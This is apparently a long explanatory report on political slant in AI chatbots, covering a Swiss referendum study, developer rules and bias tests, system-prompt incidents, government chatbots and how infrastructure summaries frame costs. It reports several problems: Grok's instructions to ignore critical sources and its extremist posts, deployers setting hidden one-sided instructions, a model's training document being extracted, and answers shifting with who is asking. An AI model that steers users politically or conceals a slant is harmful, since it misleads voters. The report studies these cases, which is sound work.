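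Barmettler also calculated a rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 in the referendums, and the correlation was higher in the referendums for all eight models. If each model's correlation had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 2 in 256, or 0.8 percent. How left-wing a model was on Smartvote did not predict whether it sided with the left in the referendums, though with eight models only a very strong relationship would have shown up.

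The two scales are not directly comparable. On Smartvote, a model that answers "rather yes" when a party answers "rather no" still scores 75, while opposite votes in a referendum score 0. This difference in scoring can explain why agreement fell overall, but not why it fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and only 6 for the centre-right FDP.

### Models that mostly voted no

Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large rejected most of the 48 proposals, voting yes on 3 and 8 respectively. Their votes depended little on whether yes was the progressive or the conservative choice. Grok voted no on 91 percent of the proposals in the first group and 94 percent in the second, and Mistral on 78 and 88 percent. Barmettler describes this pattern as aversion to change.

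University of Waterloo researchers found a similar pattern in chatbots' advice on policy trade-offs, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). They asked six chatbots questions such as whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if this would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. They presented each policy once as new and once as already in place. The chatbots recommended about 34 percent of the new policies and about 70 percent of the existing ones, though the trade-offs were identical.

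So the choice between "keeps the sales tax" and "raises next year's sales tax" may affect the chatbot as well as the voter. If a voter pastes in a campaign leaflet that calls the half cent a new tax, the chatbot could respond less favourably to the tax than if the leaflet calls it an existing one.

Aversion to change may also explain the shift to the centre in the referendums. Left-wing parties recommended voting for change more often than other parties did, so a model that rejects more proposals moves away from them without becoming right-wing. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate once a proposal has downsides. But the summaries contained no opposing arguments, whereas the Smartvote prompts did, and a 4,000-franc minimum wage is already quite concrete. The study shows that the two tests disagree, but the reason is less clear.

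### What the models may have remembered

The results of the votes may also have influenced the models' answers. Most of the votes took place before the newest models came out, and news reports about the votes were probably in the training text. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48 proposals, while Grok matched it on only 60 percent.

Barmettler checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release. Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80 percent of earlier results and 75 percent of later ones. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 75 and 62.5 percent. Neither drop is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so one vote changes the figure by 12.5 percentage points. The check is of very little use for GPT-5.4, which was new when the last of these votes was held.

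Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift to the centre, because knowing who won does not determine which party a model matches. This is only partly right, because a model that reproduces nearly every result will agree most with whichever party was most often on the winning side, and centre parties tend to win often. Memory is a less likely explanation for models such as Grok that matched fewer results.

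The source text may also influence the results. The Swiss government writes the booklets and also recommends how to vote, so its summaries may make its position sound reasonable. DeepSeek's model agreed with the government on 89.1 percent of votes and with the Centre party on 88.4 percent. Barmettler interprets this as centrism, but the figures would be the same if the model had followed the government's wording.

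### The same question in four languages

The language of the question had almost no effect on some models' answers and a large effect on others'. The table shows each model's percentage of yes votes in each language, then the percentage of proposals on which it gave the same answer in every language it answered in.

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
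| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 94 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50 |

Mistral's 82 percent yes share in Romansh excludes the 42 percent of questions it refused to answer. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the share to about 48 percent, still far above its 17 percent in German. The differences between languages did not match the real voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, so the models were apparently not imitating each language's voters. Some of the inconsistency may come from wording rather than language. Barmettler used one wording per language, and rewording a question in German might also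 have changed some answers.

Refusals varied just as unpredictably. When questions came with a summary, Gemini refused 98 percent of those in German and 54 percent of those in Romansh, but it refused 13 percent of the German questions that came with the full text. Extra text had the opposite effect on Grok, which refused 50 to 73 percent of the longer French questions and 22 to 27 percent of the longer German ones, but fewer than 9 percent in all other cases. Depending on the chatbot, a voter who gets no answer could therefore get one by pasting in either more of the booklet or less of it.

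### What a slant score can predict

Grok illustrates how much the method matters.

| Source | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| *AI’s Political Architecture* | American readers rated its answers in late summer 2025 | The most left-leaning of the major models |
| The Decoder | Short answers to political questions | Only left-wing arguments in 40 percent of answers, but more right-wing answers than any other model |
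| Bruinsma and colleagues | Texts on Swedish policies | About equally close to the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates |
| Barmettler | Votes on Swiss proposals | No to 45 of 48, whichever side proposed a change |

xAI updated Grok between some of these tests, but the Washington Post and the Swedish team both used Grok 4.3. Someone who knew only one row of the table would have had little chance of guessing the others.

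A developer's claim that its model scored near the centre on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of how the model will treat a particular ballot measure. The Swiss votes are better evidence, but they don't show how a model explains a measure, because a model that votes no when it has to choose might still describe the arguments for yes fairly. To find out how a chatbot explains the county sales tax, a tester would have to ask it for an explanation in several wordings and in every language the county's voters use. GPT-5.4's consistency in Switzerland is encouraging, but nobody can assume it for another model or an untested language.

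### Where a lean could come from

The leading explanation for this lean is training on human ratings. According to research that Barmettler reviews, models trained only to predict text start near the political centre, and later training moves them to the left. Santurkar and Durmus's comparison also suggests this. If the raters, or the people who write their instructions, favour answers that sound tolerant and careful, the model could learn mildly progressive views along with that tone. The same training could make it cautious about change, because endorsing a risky proposal may look more harmful than leaving things as they are.

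Barmettler found that the 66 models differed less from one another on the main left-right dimension than the members of most Swiss parties did. Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly when they answered in German, although their developers presumably trained them on different mixtures of text. Barmettler takes this similarity as further evidence that the training text is not the main cause of the models' political lean.

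That inference is open to question. Developers everywhere train on much of the same public internet, and The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained Grok on other chatbots' answers. Either practice would make models alike even if their raters differed. Comparing models before and after later training doesn't isolate the effect of raters' preferences, because some of the models that Santurkar and Durmus's team tested had also learned from example answers. Barmettler didn't make this comparison.

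A developer can also change a model's position on purpose. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave only the right-wing side on transgender rights, which is also the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. According to The Decoder, somebody probably intervened. The match with Musk's position is some evidence of that, but an outsider can't tell whether Grok was instructed to answer this way or its training produced the answer by accident.

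### What would count as neutral

A test can find a slant only by comparing a model with some neutral standard, and researchers use at least three.

Equal distance from the parties is the easiest to calculate, but a model can achieve it while being heavily biased against change. Grok did so in Switzerland, where it rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals about equally often. The Swedish formula scores each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on an issue and never 0, so a perfectly balanced model, which scores 0, is always 1 or 2 points away from a party. Such a model would seem closest to the party with the fewest strong opinions.

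Measuring a model's slant against expert consensus does not depend on which parties a country has, but it works only for questions on which experts agree. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used the consensus among academic economists as its standard for six beliefs, including the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. By that standard, a chatbot that contradicts this claim is not slanted, even if one party dislikes the answer. Experts can estimate what the county sales tax would raise and who would pay it, but they have no special authority on whether better roads are worth the money.

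Readers also have to be willing to believe an accurate explanation. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed one of these economic beliefs with ChatGPT. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the conversation changed their minds 28 percent less than it did for people who had read no such message. Those who read the message also argued more with the chatbot, although its instructions were the same.

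Hall prefers answers that both sides accept on questions about values, but wants models to state facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. His example of misplaced neutrality is a 2024 answer in which Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. He also concedes that neutrality can favour the status quo. Large surveys are too expensive to repeat often, but he warns that language models cannot yet predict readers' ratings accurately. That inaccuracy also casts doubt on developers' own tests of even-handedness, which use models as judges.

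A county could at least test whether both sides accept an official text. It could show supporters and opponents an explanation of the sales tax and ask them whether it was fair. It would also have to check what they had learned, because an explanation can please both sides by being vague.

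## Who sets a model's instructions and defaults

Before a voter asks a chatbot about a county sales tax, the developer has trained the model to treat political topics in a certain way, the deployer may have added its own instructions, and one of them has decided where the model looks things up. The county can rewrite its own leaflet on the tax if residents call it unfair, but it cannot rewrite the chatbot's answer.

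### The developer's written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, including how they should frame information. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering. It says that when people disagree about a topic, the model should make the best case for each position, but give more space to positions that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Claude should give balanced information, generally not volunteer political opinions, and choose neutral words over loaded ones where possible.

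These standards could lead to different explanations of the same measure. Suppose the county's unions, business groups and newspapers all support the sales tax, and only a small taxpayers' association opposes it. Under OpenAI's rule, a model could reasonably give the association one sentence in four. The association's members might not consider that fair, which would count against the explanation under Anthropic's rule. Neither rule helps a model choose between "keeps the sales tax" and "raises next year's sales tax", since both phrases are accurate and neither is loaded.

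The rules on balance are also only defaults. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and its *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. ("Developer" here means a deployer, a business that builds a product on the model.) Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but balance on political topics is a user-level rule, so deployers and users can both change it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its view. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know about the instruction. It is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could prevent users from forming informed opinions.

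Anthropic also lets deployers turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for practising debates. A group campaigning against the county tax could therefore build a ballot helper that presents only its own case. Both companies prohibit some kinds of deception, so the group would be less likely to break their rules if it put its name on the helper. If a voter suspected a slant and asked to see the instructions, OpenAI's models would not reveal them by default. Claude should admit that it has a confidential system prompt if asked, but it does not have to reveal the contents.

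### How the rules reach the model

A published rule has no effect until the developer trains the model to follow it. Anthropic does this partly through "character training", which rewards the model for answers that fit a list of traits. Since early 2024, it has trained models on traits related to political even-handedness, such as avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec.

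The public can read such rules only when a developer releases them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and published the full constitution in January 2026. The constitution is more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt, so someone who had read only the system prompt would have missed most of the written guidance.

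### Tests that developers set for themselves

Both companies also measure whether their models are politically balanced. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a charged one calls for the military because "our country is being invaded".

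OpenAI used its GPT-5 thinking model to grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, with liberal ones having a larger effect than conservative ones.

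OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones.

Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political viewpoints. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the requests ranged from essays to jokes. AI graders checked whether a model put equal effort into both answers, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused to help. A model that wrote three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, slightly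 behind Grok 4 at 96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The choice of grader can affect these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, and Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. When developers write a grader's instructions, they decide what counts as balance, including whether such a pair qualifies.

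Developers also decide what their tests leave out. OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems choose the sources, but a chatbot would usually need to search to explain a new county tax. Anthropic's paired prompts can detect a model that gives one side more thorough answers, but not one whose answers to both sides are equally vague or equally cautious about change. They can also miss a model that writes equally thorough persuasive essays for both sides but favors one side when answering an open question.

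In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the technology site Ars Technica objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mostly tests whether ChatGPT voices opinions, amplifies users' emotions or covers one side. The objection is a little harsh, because one-sided coverage is a large part of what most people mean by bias. But the test does reward a model for sounding detached, and a detached explanation of the sales tax could still give today's rate as the only comparison.

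In Anthropic's favour, it published its method and questions, so outsiders can repeat the test, and it reported that two competitors scored higher than its own models. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations. None of this replaces a test that uses official texts, and neither company has described one.

### A few lines in the system prompt

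Changing a system prompt is much faster than training a model. Anthropic has added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, which it says is not foolproof but can make "a substantial difference" to the model's answers. The company publicised this work in November 2025, when the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The timing does not prove that political pressure caused the change, and Anthropic began training for even-handedness before that administration took office.

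The clearest examples come from Grok. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts so outsiders could check them.

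Publishing the instructions did not prevent a worse failure two months later. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the instruction and later blamed a separate update, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. One of these was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend politically correct people. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

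Outsiders can't easily tell which line of the prompt caused which posts, because xAI changed several things within a few days. The experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is better evidence of what each line does, since they removed Grok's guidelines one at a time. Someone reading the prompt would have struggled to predict that a line about mainstream narratives would affect answers about abortion, so publishing a prompt is useful, but people also have to test what it does.

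Developers change prompts and models for ordinary reasons too. In January 2026, OpenAI updated a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On August 6, free ChatGPT users got a new default model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Some other OpenAI products kept running July versions of models with the same names as the new ones. Two neighbours who both say they asked GPT-5.6 about the county tax may therefore have used different models.

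### Which sources the model uses

Developers choose some sources by hand. Since October 2026, OpenAI has supplied ChatGPT users in the United States with registration deadlines, voting locations and similar information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic planned a banner sending users to TurboVote, which the same nonprofit runs. Relying on Democracy Works is sensible for facts that officials can confirm, but a mistake it makes could reach users of both chatbots.

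No comparable source exists for the arguments about a county measure, so a chatbot has to search the web for them. Anthropic used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to test whether its models would search. Opus 4.7 did so in 92 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 95 percent. These figures show how often the models searched, but not which pages they found or relied on.

### What the model will not discuss

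When a chatbot refuses to explain a ballot measure, voters must rely on whatever explanation they find next. OpenAI's Model Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the accepted account. But its rule against such refusals is only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so a deployer can easily tell its chatbot not to discuss ballot measures. That may be prudent for a bank, but a county that did the same would send voters elsewhere for an explanation of its own proposal.

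Governments can also impose refusals. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third of the questions, compared with under 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. When Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and more often inaccurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

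Chinese models presumably learn from a more heavily censored internet, which could explain part of this pattern. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions, and it shrank on less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that technical and market differences cannot fully explain the gap between models. A short or false answer is harder to notice than a refusal, since the reader has no sign that anything is missing. The study does not show whether these models also distort foreign laws, about which the Chinese government often has no view.

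### What the user adds

The person asking also influences the answer, sometimes without meaning to. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes how researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the American presidential election almost every day from July to November 2024, collecting more than 16 million answers. Adding "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to a question changed the answers, though more in some models than in others.

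A voter who mentions being a Democrat may want an answer suited to Democrats, so tailoring is not always a fault. But someone who mentions it in passing and then asks what the county measure does would probably expect the same explanation as anyone else. Sarah Cen, the study's lead author, suggests that developers have chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and narrow it down as the conversation continues. For an official text, this would at least give every voter the same starting point.

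The models' answers also changed over the campaign, so a fairness test from July would have been out of date by November. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris became more associated with "charismatic", "compassionate" and "strategic", and Trump with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that the news did not necessarily cause these changes, and unannounced updates to the models could have contributed.

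The researchers also found a way around the models' general refusal to predict who would win. They could infer predictions by asking, in effect, whose voters were more typical of the electorate. When a developer blocks a direct question, the model keeps whatever it learned about the answer, and that may still influence its replies to other questions.

### Governments as customers

The U.S. government buys a lot of software, which gives it influence over how developers train their models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of such a dogma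 and names none from the right, so its definition of neutrality is itself a case of emphasis framing.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), it was still unclear that October how a company could comply. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance that relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain documents such as a model's acceptable use policy and a summary of its training and known limitations. They can ask for more, including bias test results and details of system prompts. This is more practical than requiring a certain score, because scores depend so much on the test. But it may leave an agency judging neutrality from the developer's own evaluation.

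The order permits a developer to build in a political judgment if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it. That exception would be a reasonable rule for explanations of laws generally, since readers can allow for a slant they know about. But the order covers only what federal agencies buy, not a county's chatbot or the version of ChatGPT that a voter uses at home. A developer may still find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than a separate one for the government.

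### Governments as deployers

Some governments run their own chatbots. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it was giving them advice that would break the law if followed. Its answers wrongly stated that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. All three errors favoured the business owners the chatbot was built to serve. The workers and tenants who would have lost out were not part of the conversation, so they could not correct the answers.

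The city added warnings and left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it functionally unusable in January 2026 and said he would shut it down to save money. Linking each answer to the city's rules would have helped careful users, but a shop owner who uses an official chatbot to avoid reading the rules is unlikely to check them afterwards.

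Britain was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using pages from the government's website. The Government Digital Service began with small trials and published what went wrong. In the first trial, nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. Some users also underestimated the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A larger trial from November 2024 was open to up to 15,000 business users and added filters, including some to stop the chatbot from taking political positions. In 2025 the government said it would bring the chatbot to its new GOV.UK app.

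Restricting a chatbot to official pages keeps out campaign websites and rumours and makes errors easier to trace, but it also means every answer starts from the government's own description of its policies. A filter can block a question about which party has the better tax policy, but it won't detect that a page compares a new tax only with the rate that makes it look smallest. The Swiss referendum study had a similar weakness, because its models relied on summaries by a government that was also recommending how to vote. This hardly matters for a chatbot about benefits or business permits, but a government that used one to explain a contested proposal would need to include its opponents' arguments.

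### Who can see and change each layer

Voters see only the answer, and often the links below it. The table shows who controls the rest.

| Layer | Who decides | Can the public see it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The developer | Yes, if the developer publishes them | The developer; deployers and users can override many defaults |
| Training | The developer, under pressure from governments and large customers | Only in outline | The developer, by training or releasing another version |
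| System prompt | The developer in its own chatbot, and the deployer in other products | Anthropic and xAI publish theirs; other deployers can keep theirs secret | Whoever runs the service, within minutes |
| Sources | The developer, the deployer and any search engine they use | Usually the links, but not why the system chose them | The same companies; website owners can influence the results |
| Refusals | The developer and the deployer, and in China also the state | Partly, in published rules; otherwise by asking and getting no answer | Whoever set the rule |
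| Question | The user | No, unless the user shares it | The user |

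## How infrastructure plans are summarised

A voter who doubts a summary of the county sales tax can look up the rate in the measure. A road plan is harder to check because much of it is prediction. Planners estimate the road's cost, traffic and noise, and nobody can check those estimates until years after the decision.

Planners also have to choose what to compare the road with. They usually use a forecast of what would happen without it, which they call the *baseline*. The worse they expect traffic to get without the road, the more time the road appears to save. They also decide which alternatives to study. A bypass may be the best of three possible routes and still be worse value than improving the junctions on the existing road, but a summary can't show that if nobody studied the junctions.

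These planners generally work for the project's *sponsor*, the agency or company that wants to build it. The sponsor usually writes the summary as well.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, motorways and many other large projects need an environmental impact assessment before the authorities can approve them. *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011) requires the project's sponsor to supply a report for the assessment, including a non-technical summary for the public. The sponsor must describe the likely significant effects, the measures to reduce them, and the reasonable alternatives it studied, with the main reasons for its choice. An option the sponsor never studied can therefore be missing from both the full report and the summary.

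The rules on uncertainty have become stricter. In the European Union's original 2011 wording, the summary covered headings 1 to 6 of an annex, while technical difficulties and gaps in knowledge came under heading 8. A sponsor could admit in the full report that it had little data on noise and leave this out of the summary. A 2014 amendment extended the summary to points 1 to 8 of a rewritten annex, which include the baseline and the main uncertainties. The directive still does not require a cost-benefit analysis. Sponsors usually put the price and time savings in a separate business case, so someone could read a legally complete summary without learning what the road costs.

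Professional guidance is mostly about clarity. *Effective Non-Technical Summaries for Environmental Impact Assessment* (2023), from IEMA, a British body for environmental professionals, calls for a concise account that lets the public understand a development and its likely significant effects. *Non-Technical Summary* (2015), from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), recommends plain language, a coherent narrative and graphics.

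In an American survey by associations of state transport officials and engineering companies, cited in *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents*, 78 percent of respondents saw a problem with the overall quality of environmental documents. They complained that the documents were too long, were poorly organised and failed to reach conclusions. Officials also depend on summaries. *Improving Regulatory Efficiency* found that regulators spent an average of 40 percent of their reading time on them, and that easy-to-read versions took 77 percent less time to read.

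None of these figures measures slant. *Investigating communication of findings in environmental impact assessment* (2024) comes closer by treating legitimacy as part of good communication, alongside readability. A direct test would count how many of the harms in a large number of full reports also appear in the summaries, then do the same for the benefits.

### One bypass, three summaries

Suppose a region of 400,000 households is considering a bypass around a town. It would cost 400 million euros, and the road agency would have to demolish 60 homes. Traffic noise would fall for 2,000 residents and rise for 500. In the opening year, 20,000 trips a day would each take 6 minutes less than without the bypass. The trip takes 24 minutes today. Planners expect it to take 22 minutes with the bypass and, because traffic is growing, 28 minutes without it.

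Three organisations summarise the plan:

- **The road agency:** "The bypass will save drivers 2,000 hours a day and bring quieter streets to 2,000 residents. Another 500 will have more noise. It will cost €400 million and require the demolition of 60 homes, fewer than 0.02 percent of homes in the region."
- **A residents' group:** "Sixty households will lose their homes and 500 people will live with more noise. The region will spend €400 million to turn a 24-minute drive into a 22-minute one."
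- **A taxpayers' association:** "The bypass will cost the equivalent of €1,000 for every household in the region. It will shorten 20,000 trips a day by 6 minutes. Four people will get less noise for each one who gets more, and 60 homes will go."

All three match the plan. The table marks the choices behind them.

| Choice | Road agency | Residents' group | Taxpayers' association |
|---|---|---|---|
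| Baseline | The opening year without a bypass | Today | The opening year without a bypass |
| Unit | Hours a day for all drivers; homes as a share of the region | Minutes per trip; homes as a number | Euros per household; minutes per trip; noise as a ratio |
| Group | Drivers and residents, mainly those who gain | People who lose their homes or their quiet | Every household in the region |
| Order | Time saved first, demolition last | Demolition first, time saved last | Cost first, demolition last |

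The agency's 2,000 hours and the association's 6 minutes are the same fact:

20,000 trips × 6 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours

Anyone who knows the number of trips can convert one figure into the other, so this is equivalence framing. But the saving sounds much larger as 2,000 hours a day than as 6 minutes a trip. Planners often add up such minutes and put a monetary value on them. At 15 euros an hour, the bypass would save time worth 30,000 euros a day, or about 11 million euros a year.

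The residents get 2 minutes because they compare the trip with the bypass to the trip today. The agency's comparison better measures the bypass's effect, since the comparison with today also includes 4 minutes of extra congestion that the planners expect anyway. But the residents' figure is the change drivers will notice. An explanation could easily give both: "The trip takes 24 minutes now and would take 22 with the bypass or 28 without it."

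None of the three summaries mentions an alternative. Suppose better junctions would cost 50 million euros, save 4 of the 6 minutes and leave all 60 homes standing. The bypass would then cost 350 million euros more than the junctions to save the last 2 minutes, and a reader might well want to know that before any of the other figures.

### What a single number leaves out

All three organisations also use "will" when describing the cost and the traffic, as if somebody had already measured them.

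Past forecasts give little reason for such confidence. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was about 20 percent for roads, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 45 percent for rail. In a 2005 study of demand, the same researchers found that new rail lines carried on average about half the passengers forecast. For half of the roads, actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 percent, though road forecasts were not consistently too high.

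Later work on roads is somewhat more reassuring. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,291 road projects and found that traffic averaged 6 percent below the forecast. The typical error in either direction was 17 percent.

Researchers disagree about why projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest estimates would not so consistently be too low, and that sponsors underestimate costs on purpose to win approval. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that overruns are measured from the early estimate on which a government based its decision, so the cost of anything it added to the project later counts as an overrun. That objection weakens the charge of lying, but it matters less to someone reading a summary before the decision, because the early estimate is the number they are given.

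If the bypass overran its budget by the average for roads, it would cost 480 million euros, or 1,200 per household. If traffic were 17 percent above or below the forecast and each trip still saved 6 minutes, drivers would save between 1,660 and 2,340 hours a day. A sponsor that leaves out the ten words "similar roads have cost about a fifth more than planned" has made a framing choice, because readers then weigh the benefits against a price that looks certain. Bad estimates can also have legal consequences. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court annulled a national vote because of one.

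### AI in the planning office

Officials already use AI at several stages of planning. England's ministry for housing and planning (MHCLG) is developing Extract, which turns old planning documents into structured data, and testing a prototype that helps councils process routine applications, according to its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Mistakes in these tools can affect later summaries. If Extract misreads the boundary of a conservation area on an old map, an explanation that relies on its data will be wrong even if the wording is fair.

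Officials also ask general chatbots for briefings. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes tests of prompts that officials might write. In one example, the tester changed only which German politician the briefing was for, from one on the centre-left to one on the centre-right. The chatbot then reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. This did not happen every time, and the tests were small. Still, an official who mentions that a briefing on the bypass is for a minister who likes roads may get a different account of the evidence without asking for one.

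The known tools for residents help them reply to plans more than understand them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, quotes the researcher Chris Schmitz, who points out that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. A resident can also give a general chatbot an assessment of several hundred pages and ask what it means for one street. That could be very useful, but some models skipped the middle of long parliamentary debates, so they might also miss a plan's noise chapter if it is in the middle.

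When objecting gets easier, officials have more objections to read, and they are turning to AI for that as well. American agencies, which must invite comments on the environmental effects of many projects, have begun to build tools for this work. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) warns that agencies could face lawsuits and lose public trust if the tools misinterpret or ignore what people wrote.

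In a trial in Greater Cambridge, a tool called PlanAI cut the time to analyse comments on a plan from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five other English planning authorities then tried it and reported time savings of around 90 percent, but MHCLG notes that some spent two to three weeks redacting and formatting replies and rerunning the tool. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports also failed to show which issues had drawn many replies and which only a few. Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising, and about 5 percent did.

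### How Consult sorted the water review

The best-documented tool of this kind is Consult, which the British government's Incubator for AI built to analyse replies to public consultations. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used it in a review of water regulation in England and Wales. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

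In its own account, the Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns by environmental and activist groups. It merged two campaigns' answers with the rest where the questions matched its own. It considered the 4,146 responses from the other two campaigns separately because they had not followed its questionnaire. Policy experts themselves read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and charities. The two hours were therefore only a small part of the analysis, and the headline figure seems to include responses that needed different treatment.

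*Consult*, a public record from DSIT, the department that runs the Incubator, sets out the steps. A language model first classifies each reply by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of replies, merges similar ones, rewords them and labels each reply with the themes it mentions. Officials can edit the list of themes before the model applies it.

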